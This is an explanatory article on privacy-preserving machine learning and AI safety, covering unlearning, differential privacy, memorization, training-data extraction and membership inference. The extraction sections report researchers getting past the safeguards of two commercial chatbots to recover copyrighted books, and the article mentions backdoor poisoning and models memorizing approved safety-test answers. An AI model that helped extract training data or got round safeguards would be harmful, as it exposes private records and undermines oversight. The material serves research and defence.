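# Privacy-preserving machine learning and AI safety: whether cryptographic methods and unlearning can make models safer

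## What privacy techniques protect and what AI safety needs

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a family of methods for training, running and testing machine-learning models while keeping some of the information involved secret. Cryptographers, statisticians and computer scientists developed most of these methods for ordinary confidentiality problems. A hospital may want to contribute patient records to a study without disclosing them, or a company may want to rent computing power without showing its files to the provider. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or faults in the systems themselves. People who work on AI safety have since taken an interest in the same methods. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) proposed using them to let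 outsiders examine a company's model without receiving a copy. Other researchers hope to remove what models have learned about weapons.

### How a language model learns and how people use it

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights.

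Training sets the weights. The developer takes an example, a stretch of text from the training data, and at each position compares the model's prediction with the word that came next. The loss measures the error at each position. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the correct word was "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it was "that". The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and computes the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta repeated this over more than 15 trillion tokens.

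Each training example slightly adjusts billions of numbers in a model, and its adjustments are combined with those from all the other examples. An administrator therefore can't locate and delete a training example as they could a record in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that "removing" data from a model typically means training a new model without the data, at great expense.

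Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a model that can continue any text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as instructions paired with good answers. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, which can make it better or worse.

Using the model does not change its weights. A user types a question, called the prompt. The company's server adds its own standing instructions before the prompt and runs the whole text through the model to pick the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The company usually does this on machines it owns or rents, and it receives every question in readable form. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models privately. Others keep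 the weights closed and offer access through an app or an API, which lets other people's software send requests.

An AI product usually contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include filters that block harmful requests and answers. A person who downloads open weights gets the model without those filters.

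### Four secrets and the people they are kept from

The traditional privacy concern is training data. Text from the web contains phone numbers and email addresses, and Jurafsky and Martin note that attempts to filter them out sometimes fail. The potential attackers are users of the finished model. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, survey the main attacks, including extraction, which recovers training text from a model, and membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training data. Institutions that train a model together must also guard against each other. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "honest-but-curious" partner, who follows the agreed procedure but analyses everything received along the way.

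The user's query is kept secret from the company that runs the model and from whoever owns the computers. The reply is also kept secret, since it often reveals the query. Bluemke and colleagues mention therapy apps that use language models, where the provider has good reason to check the quality of the answers but patients can reasonably object to the provider reading them.

Developers want to keep a model's weights secret from competitors and from thieves who want the model without its filters. Sharing the weights with even a friendly auditor is risky, because whoever receives information controls it from then on, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it along. Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem. Securing the weights file is only a partial defence. Wang and Luan also describe model extraction, in which an attacker builds a working imitation of a model from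 its answers to a limited number of queries.

Test questions have to stay hidden from the developer. A test measures ability only if the model has not already trained on the answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such contamination among the reasons test results poorly reflect real performance. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, warn that companies could "teach to the test" by training on an auditor's prompts. Some questions are also dangerous to make public, such as those a government uses to test models on biological weapons.

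The developer and the examiner may therefore each hold a secret from the other, and Beers and Toner report a trial of this situation. Anthropic supplied a model, the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions, and the nonprofit OpenMined brought the two together inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer. The institute could not read the weights and Anthropic could not read the questions, though Anthropic saw the code that fed them to the model. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours. Neither the model nor the questions were actually secret, since the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. The trial is good evidence that two wary parties can agree on such a procedure and carry it out, but weaker evidence about the largest models, for which Beers and Toner expect significant engineering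 work.

### What safety requires

Privacy is usually one of several categories in lists of what can go wrong with AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on generative AI into evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. Four safety aims matter for the techniques discussed here, and they have less in common than one might expect.

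One safety need is to limit hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, such as weapons-related biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Another goal is to resist data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change the model's behavior. The change may be a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing is likely to miss it. Poisoned text is hard to keep out because trillions of tokens are too many for people to read before training, and much of the text comes from websites that strangers can edit.

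Developers also need to detect misuse once the model is deployed, such as a user asking for malware or splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. An earlier update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that any single failure does less damage. For monitoring, a person or a program normally inspects conversations, which private queries are meant to prevent.

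Outsiders may also need to check a developer's claims. A regulator may want to know whether a model passed its safety test, or whether the model now answering the public is the one the auditor examined. According to Beers and Toner, a developer could game an audit by deleting records of the model's outputs or by swapping the audited model for another.

A promise of privacy does not by itself cover poisoning or model safety. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* explains that these may share evidence with privacy but need different guarantees, and that using the word "privacy" for all of them obscures which property a person is claiming.

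### The techniques side by side

Some techniques act on what the model learns. Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, measure the strength of this guarantee, and smaller values mean a stronger one. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) explains that under DP, even an attacker who knows every other record can learn only a limited amount about the remaining one. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it acts as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge, which researchers call the forget set. Data filtering, a simpler technique, removes unwanted material before training.

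Other techniques control who sees what while a computation runs. In federated learning, the data stays with its owners, who send only model updates. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

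The guarantees differ in kind as well as in strength. A mathematical guarantee holds against every attack its assumptions cover, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A hardware guarantee depends on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody finding a way to break into the chip. A measured guarantee is based only on how well certain attacks worked when researchers tried them, so a better attack may later change the result.

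| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Kind of guarantee | Safety aim it might serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The influence of any one training record | Anyone who uses or holds the finished model | Mathematical | Resisting poisoned data, if the attacker controls few records |
| Machine unlearning | The forget set | Users of the altered model | Only measured, for most methods used on language models | Limiting hazardous knowledge; undoing poisoning |
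| Data filtering | Material removed before training | The model, and so its users | Only measured | Limiting hazardous knowledge; resisting poisoned data |
| Federated learning | Raw training data | The developer and the other contributors | Only measured, since updates can leak information | None directly; poisoned data may be harder to spot |
| Homomorphic encryption | The query, or another input | The operator of the computer | Mathematical | Detecting misuse without reading conversations |
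| Secure multiparty computation | Each party's input | The other parties | Mathematical, if not too many parties collude | Outside checks; detecting misuse |
| Secure enclave with attestation | Queries, weights, training data or test questions | The machine's operator and the other parties | Hardware-based | Outside checks; detecting misuse |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights or training data | The person checking the claim | Mathematical | Outside checks |

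### Hiding data and limiting capability

The entries for hazardous knowledge are the least reliable in the table, as an example from Bogen and colleagues shows. A high-school chemistry curriculum is harmless, and millions of people have legitimate uses for it, but someone could combine the information in it to derive formulas for toxic molecules. A developer who wants a model that cannot supply such formulas may have no specific document to delete, since the formulas need not appear in any of the textbooks. Deleting the whole curriculum would leave a model that knows no chemistry.

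Privacy techniques do not help much with this model, even when they work perfectly. DP limits how much any single textbook influences the weights, but the model can still learn reactions that thousands of books teach. Encrypting the textbooks during training would keep the operator of the computers from reading them, but the model would learn the same chemistry. The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a regulator that the model trained only on an approved list of books. The regulator would still not know what the model can derive from them.

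Privacy concerns whether particular data influenced a model and who can see that data, while safety often concerns what the model can do, regardless of which data it learned from. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction within unlearning in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a set of specific, identifiable data points, whereas a capability has no such target. They argue that even after a model has successfully unlearned a particular chemical synthesis, it may reconstruct the synthesis by combining the benign knowledge that remains. Bogen and colleagues add that users can also supply the missing facts in the prompt.

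The line is not perfectly sharp. A model can infer something about a person's health from the records of similar people, even if that person's own record was never in the training data, so privacy also has a capability problem. Conversely, some dangerous knowledge is found in only a few identifiable places, so removing the right documents may help. Bogen and colleagues give the example of the smallpox virus's molecular structure. Privacy techniques suit poisoning better still, because the harm comes from particular records. Limiting how much any record can influence the model is the right sort of defence, at least while the attacker controls only a few of them.

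With outside checks, secrecy is itself the obstacle. Developers turn auditors away on the grounds that access would expose model weights or user data. Techniques that keep these hidden address that objection directly, but they don't oblige anyone to agree to an audit. In the deployments Beers and Toner describe, the company could still refuse any question the researchers proposed, so Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop.

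## How models leak their training data

A model holds some of the text it trained on, though usually a small part. Developers assume this when they refuse outside access because it would expose user data. Memorization means storing specific training text in a form that allows it to be reproduced.

### Why models memorize

Memorizing training data lowers a model's loss. Suppose that an email in the training data ends with a ten-digit phone number. Grammar and general knowledge help a model predict the words of the email, but not the digits. If each digit is one token, the best a model can do without storing the number is to give each digit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, per digit. Memorization therefore lowers the loss most on rare and random strings, since a model can predict much of an ordinary sentence from patterns found in millions of other sentences.

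However, a single appearance among trillions of tokens barely changes the weights, and later training may undo that change. Models are much more likely to memorize text that appears many times. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites copy.

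Training on the same data repeatedly increases memorization much as duplicates do. Larger models also tend to memorize more. Researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and the 8B version far less. But they could also extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* in pieces from Llama 3.1 70B and only about 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size from another company, so choices made during training must also have a large effect.

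### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model assigns a sequence a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the sequence can be encoded in 100 bits with the model's help, so the model must have stored the other 604. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

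Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter depend on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, with the lower end from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the whole model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for adapters on one model and warns that the true capacity may be higher.

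A model can retain almost none of its training data and still contain a particular document in full. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training data of one such model at around 7 terabytes, so it can have stored only a tiny fraction of it. But 3.6 gigabytes is also enough for some 13,000 uncompressed texts the length of *The Great Gatsby*. The 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation, because the capacity measurements come from models with at most 20 million parameters.

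### Testing for extraction

The usual test is discoverable extraction. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the next 50 (the suffix). In the simplest version, the model always picks its most probable next token, and only an exact match counts. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) distinguishes discoverable extraction from extractable memorization, a broader category in which any prompt may be used to draw out the text.

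Real systems usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the probability that a model produces the suffix is more informative than a yes or no. That probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens, each given everything before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as extracted at 0.1% or more, which requires an average of about 87% per token. At that threshold, someone would need about 1,000 tries to see the passage once, but researchers can calculate its probability from one run through the model.

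Exact matching misses a copied passage if a single comma has changed. For short suffixes, researchers may allow a few edits. For whole books, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured near-verbatim recall. They found runs of identical words in the book and the output, joined runs separated by at most two words, and discarded anything under 20 words. They then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and kept only blocks of at least 100 words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in those blocks divided by the number of words in the book.

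An exact match with training data does not always show memorization, since a model can complete "once upon a" without having memorized any particular fairy tale. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. One test used ten-token suffixes from Wikipedia on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model reproduced 7.54% of the training suffixes, but the comparison passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were ordinary prediction.

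This comparison also helps answer an objection from Morris and colleagues. In their experiments, once the training set was large enough, models completed unseen passages about as often as training passages, so generalization explained all the apparent extraction. But they had carefully removed duplicates, which are a main cause of memorization. Their result is a good reason to distrust extraction counts that lack a comparison group, but it does not explain why models reproduce long, distinctive passages.

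### From scattered snippets to whole books

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and filtered it for likely training data. They recovered hundreds of verbatim examples, according to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026). In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues obtained training text from ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts. Nasr's team had no access to the real training data and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that stood in for it, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

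Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorization book by book, testing 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection known to be in several training sets. They ran the 50-token test at every tenth character of each book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, and most books showed little or no memorization. But the model had memorized almost all of *1984* and about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly.

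The researchers then gave Llama the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. As a check, they ran the 50-token test on books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Extraction also worked on commercial chatbots. Ahmed and colleagues tested four in August and September 2025. In the best run for each, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Most of their experiments, which covered thirteen books, recovered 10% or less. These results indicate how much a determined person could extract from those systems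 rather than how much a typical user would see.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how much three open models repeat their training data with and without a deliberate attempt to extract it. They searched the full training data for text matching each output. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the longest run of tokens shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18, compared with 25 to 32 in an attack that used the start of a training document as the prompt. With no prompt or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much as under attack, or more, in three of four comparisons. Most of this text was duplicated licenses, code and templates.

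### Detecting whether a record was used

Membership inference is a more limited attack than extraction, since the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. This can still be damaging if the training set consists of patients at one clinic, because it reveals that the person was a patient there.

Membership inference is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a record was not in the training data, and the attacker rejects it if the model's loss on the record is unusually low. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so a strong attack judges the loss against what is normal for that record. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called LiRA, in which the attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of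 data. Each record is therefore in the training set of some models but not others, which gives two distributions of losses for the record, one from models trained on it and one from models that were not. The attacker then checks which distribution better fits the target model's loss on the record.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack's success. For example, two attacks might be tested on 1,000 records from the training set (members) and 1,000 from outside it (non-members). Attack A labels 600 members and 400 non-members as members. Its accuracy is 60%, but only 60% of its member labels are correct, so nobody can be confident about any one person. Attack B labels only 20 members and one non-member as members. Its accuracy is about 51%, barely better than guessing, but 20 of its 21 member labels are correct, so it is a much greater threat to those 20 people's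 privacy.

Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it wrongly labels as members). Attack B has a true-positive rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Many studies also give the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random outsider. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, but the AUC is also an average, so it can hide an attack like B.

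Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeated passes raised it. The AUC was 0.620 for a model trained with one pass over its data and 0.744 for a model of the same size trained with two passes over half the data. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. But at the strictest false-positive rates, where an attacker can be most confident that a flagged example was in the training data, the attack found fewer members after the later passes than after the earlier ones.

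Morris and colleagues, however, fitted a formula for the success of a simpler attack based on loss alone. It predicts that the attack does no better than guessing on an average record in a modern language model's training set, because that set is so large relative to the model. The formula does not cover unusual records that the model has memorized.

Fine-tuning data leaks more easily than pretraining data because the datasets are small and developers often train on them repeatedly. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of a 1-billion-weight model that had been fine-tuned without differential privacy. The average AUC was 0.98 when the fine-tuning data was unlike the pretraining data and 1.00 when it was similar. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own records should worry more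 about leaking those records than about leaking the web text used in pretraining.

Training records that are easy to detect can still be hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records that an attack by Hayes and colleagues ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. They could not extract any of these records with meaningful probability, and the most exposed would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore pass an extraction test and still reveal which records it was trained on.

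### Withholding is not removing

A developer can train a model to decline requests for private details. This makes the model less likely to reveal memorized text, such as a phone number, in response to ordinary prompts, but the text may remain stored in the model.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this with Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published weights from before and after instruction training. They measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words. That share was as high as 92% before instruction training and between 10.5% and 24.5% after it. Further fine-tuning on novels by a different author raised it again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The fine-tuning data did not contain the test books, so their text must already have been in the weights.

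A single five-word match is weak evidence of memorization, and in tests across authors, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of under ten words. Longer matches are stronger evidence. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories produced almost no long passages, which suggests that training on real books restored access to text the model had already stored. Training a model only to withhold someone's data may therefore not satisfy their legal right to erasure.

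Training a model to withhold private information may also affect its other behavior. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, August 2026) tested this by varying the amount of such training. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Every model could draw on 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness. Some also had privacy pairs, in which the rejected answer disclosed an artificial identifier and the preferred answer did not. All training runs lasted 100 steps. The researchers repeated the runs five times on a Gemma model with 270 million weights and three times on one with 2 billion.

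The table gives the share of 150 unseen pairs of each kind in which the model assigned the better answer a higher probability.

| Privacy pairs available | Helpfulness, 270M | Harmlessness, 270M | Helpfulness, 2B | Harmlessness, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.579 | 0.461 | 0.611 | 0.444 |
| 269 | 0.580 | 0.441 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| 538 | 0.580 | 0.436 | 0.609 | 0.431 |
| 1,076 | 0.588 | 0.427 | 0.598 | 0.489 |

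These results are weak evidence for a conflict between privacy and safety. Helpfulness barely changed. Harmlessness fell steadily in the smaller model, but only by about five pairs out of 150 in total, and the larger model did not show the same pattern. Every harmlessness score is below 0.5, so even before the privacy training these models preferred the worse answer more often than not.

The study is even weaker as evidence of privacy. The identifiers became less probable, and in the larger model their average log-probability per token fell from −7.3 to −31.9. But they appeared only in the privacy pairs, so the model trained without those pairs had never seen them. The study therefore shows that training can make a string less likely, but not that it can remove one the model has memorized. Membership inference results were mixed. The overall AUC fell from 0.804 to about 0.6, but with the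 most privacy pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness examples were as easy to detect as before.

### When a leak is a safety problem

Most leaked text harms no one except perhaps its author or copyright holder, but a leaked password or API key may let whoever extracts it enter a computer system. Because keys are random strings, a model can reproduce one only if it has memorized it. Memorization usually requires repetition in the training data, and a key in widely copied code is repeated with each copy. A leaked medical history can't be made private again, but developers can cancel a leaked key if they know it has leaked.

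Test questions that leak into training data cause harm even without an attacker. They inflate scores on tests of ability, and they can make a model look safer than it is if it has memorized the approved responses to a safety test. The second error is more dangerous. Membership inference is an unreliable way to check for this contamination. It works poorly on large models, which is reassuring for privacy but means that a failed attack does not show the test was clean. A successful attack can also mislead. Hayes and colleagues point out that some earlier studies compared texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, and may have detected differences between old and new writing rather than membership. Keeping the questions private from the start is more dependable.

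Verbatim recall of hazardous documents matters most where small errors would ruin the result, as with genetic sequences. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* describes an attack that used only the outputs of Evo 2 7B, a public model trained on DNA, to recover long sequences from its training data. If a model's training data included the genome of a dangerous virus, restricting access to the original file would no longer be enough to keep the genome secret.

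Exact wording matters much less for written instructions. A model that correctly paraphrases a weapons protocol would pass every string-matching test without being any safer.

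## Training with differential privacy: the algorithm, the guarantee and the cost

Training with differential privacy limits how much a model's weights can depend on any one record. Teaching a model later to withhold memorized text may leave that text in its weights.

### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and train on each with the same randomized procedure A. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

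Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Under this guarantee, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. An outcome can be anything an observer might notice about the finished model, such as whether it completes a sentence with a particular phone number. When ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4, so an event with a 1% chance without the record has at most a 7.4% chance with it. When ε is 0.1, that chance could rise only to 1.1%. When ε is 8, the factor is about 2,981, and the guarantee no longer rules out a rise from 0.1% to certainty.

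The same inequality limits membership inference. If O is the event that the attacker labels a record as a member, the two probabilities are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an epsilon of 2 caps the true-positive rate at about 0.74%, so an attack like the one described earlier, which found 2% of members at that rate, would be impossible. An epsilon of 8 sets no limit at that false-positive rate.

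Delta covers the rare outcomes for which the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is not enough. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one of N records at random would satisfy the definition with a delta of about 1/N.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, point out that no later use of the output can weaken the guarantee. For example, someone who downloads a privately trained model and fine-tunes it on novels cannot recover more about an original training record than epsilon and delta allow.

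### One training step

DP-SGD, the standard way to train with this guarantee, modifies ordinary training by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of these gradients. VaultGemma, a language model with about 1 billion weights that Google released in September 2025, is the best worked example, because Google used DP-SGD for all of the model's pretraining and published the settings. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

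VaultGemma's training data is cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. For each training step, the program forms a random batch by including each sequence independently with the same small probability. The dataset has about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, and an average batch contains 517,989 of them, so each sequence has roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being selected in a given step. This randomness is part of the protection, since an attacker doesn't know which steps a sequence influenced. It also makes the batch size vary, which is awkward for hardware. Google's 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. The program padded smaller batches and dropped any excess from larger ones.

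The program next computes a separate gradient for every sequence, because the limit has to apply to each example. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, which takes less computation.

The program then clips each gradient. If the gradient's norm (its length, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is greater than a fixed bound C, the program shrinks the whole gradient until its norm is C. Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone. With C = 1, a gradient of norm 5 is multiplied by 0.2, and one of norm 0.4 stays as it is. A sequence containing a random phone number may have an unusually large gradient, and clipping limits how much that gradient can change the model. Choosing C is partly guesswork, because a low bound discards information and a high one requires more noise. In theory, C should be smaller when privacy is stricter, but *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially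 Private Deep Transfer Learning* reports that a larger C worked better in practice.

Once the gradients are clipped, adding or removing one sequence can change their sum by at most C. The program hides a change of that size by adding random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. VaultGemma used a noise multiplier of 0.614. The program then divides the noisy sum by the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

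The division explains why private training needs enormous batches. The noise on each entry of VaultGemma's averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.614C / 517,989, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> C. A batch of 512 with the same multiplier would give 1.2 × 10<sup>−3</sup> C, about a thousand times more. (Smaller batches also involve each sequence less often, which would permit a somewhat smaller multiplier, though nowhere near a thousand times smaller.)

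The noise in each entry is only about 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> C, but the gradient has a billion entries, so the noise vector as a whole has a norm of about √10<sup>9</sup> × 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> C, or 0.04C. The averaged gradient has a norm of at most C, and usually much less, because the gradients of different sequences point in different directions. At a batch size of 512, the noise would have a norm of about 38C, far larger than the gradient's.

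VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, each on 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In total, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over its data.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step can reveal a little about a sequence, and a program called a privacy accountant calculates how much all the steps reveal together. It needs the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps, but not the data. For any possible output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability with the sequence in the training data and its probability without it. VaultGemma's accountant calculates the distribution of this loss for one step and combines it over all 100,000 steps. Adding up the worst case for each step would give an epsilon too large to be useful. Developers usually choose epsilon and delta first, then use the accountant to find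 the least noise that achieves them. A more precise accountant therefore lets them add less noise, which improves the model without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Mistakes in implementing differentially private training are hard to notice. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) warn in *JAX-Privacy*, their paper on the software library Google used for VaultGemma, that a broken privacy mechanism often makes training go better than it should. One common shortcut is to shuffle the data and take fixed-size batches in order, but compute epsilon as though each batch were a fresh random sample. This hardly changes accuracy, but it invalidates the stated guarantee.

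An audit can catch some of these errors. The auditor plants artificial records, called canaries, in the training data with some probability, then attacks the model to find out which ones it trained on. If the attack succeeds more often than epsilon permits, there is a bug in the code or the calculation. A lower success rate is encouraging, though a stronger attack might do better. Measured leakage is often far below the published epsilon, which is an upper bound.

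The extra work also slows training. On a single consumer graphics card, small transformers (the networks behind language models) trained at 62% to 75% of their ordinary speed with this library. Older software was often much slower. This slowdown is the smaller part of the extra computing that private training requires.

### Why private models are small

The norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping holds the gradient to the same bound however large the model is. Bigger models therefore have a worse signal-to-noise ratio unless the batch grows too. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for single layers and shows that it disrupts a standard way to save compute, which is to find a good learning rate (the size of the training steps) on a small model and reuse it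 on a large one. Under DP, the useful part of each update shrinks as the layers get wider. The paper's corrected rules for reusing the learning rate worked on models up to GPT-2.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how best to use a fixed amount of computing. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They set the noise on the averaged gradient directly, at 18 levels, instead of choosing an epsilon for each run. They could then use a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of epsilon, dataset size, batch size and training length would produce each level, so one set of runs covered many privacy settings. The quantity they varied, which they call the noise-batch ratio, is the one calculated above as 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

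One study found that private training works best with much smaller models and larger batches than ordinary training. For a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but for private training with an epsilon between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

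VaultGemma, at about 53,000 tokens per weight, is within that range. Its training took roughly 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations by the usual estimate (six times the number of weights times the number of tokens). Under the 20-token rule, the same amount of computation would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights. Its developers compare VaultGemma with other 1-billion-weight models, so their comparison leaves out most of what they gave up for privacy.

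More computing lowers the loss only up to a point. For a dataset of 100 million records and an epsilon of 1, reaching the best achievable loss took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations and a model of 114 million weights, and more computing brought little or no improvement. To lower the loss further, a developer has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to weights was still closer to the ratio for an epsilon of 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training.

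These laws come from small models trained on a different task, but a revised version predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. There has been little chance to test them further, because VaultGemma was the largest open model with fully private pretraining when it came out, and no larger one seems to have followed. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still cited VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale. Private fine-tuning has been applied to larger models, and Google has used it internally on models with several billion weights.

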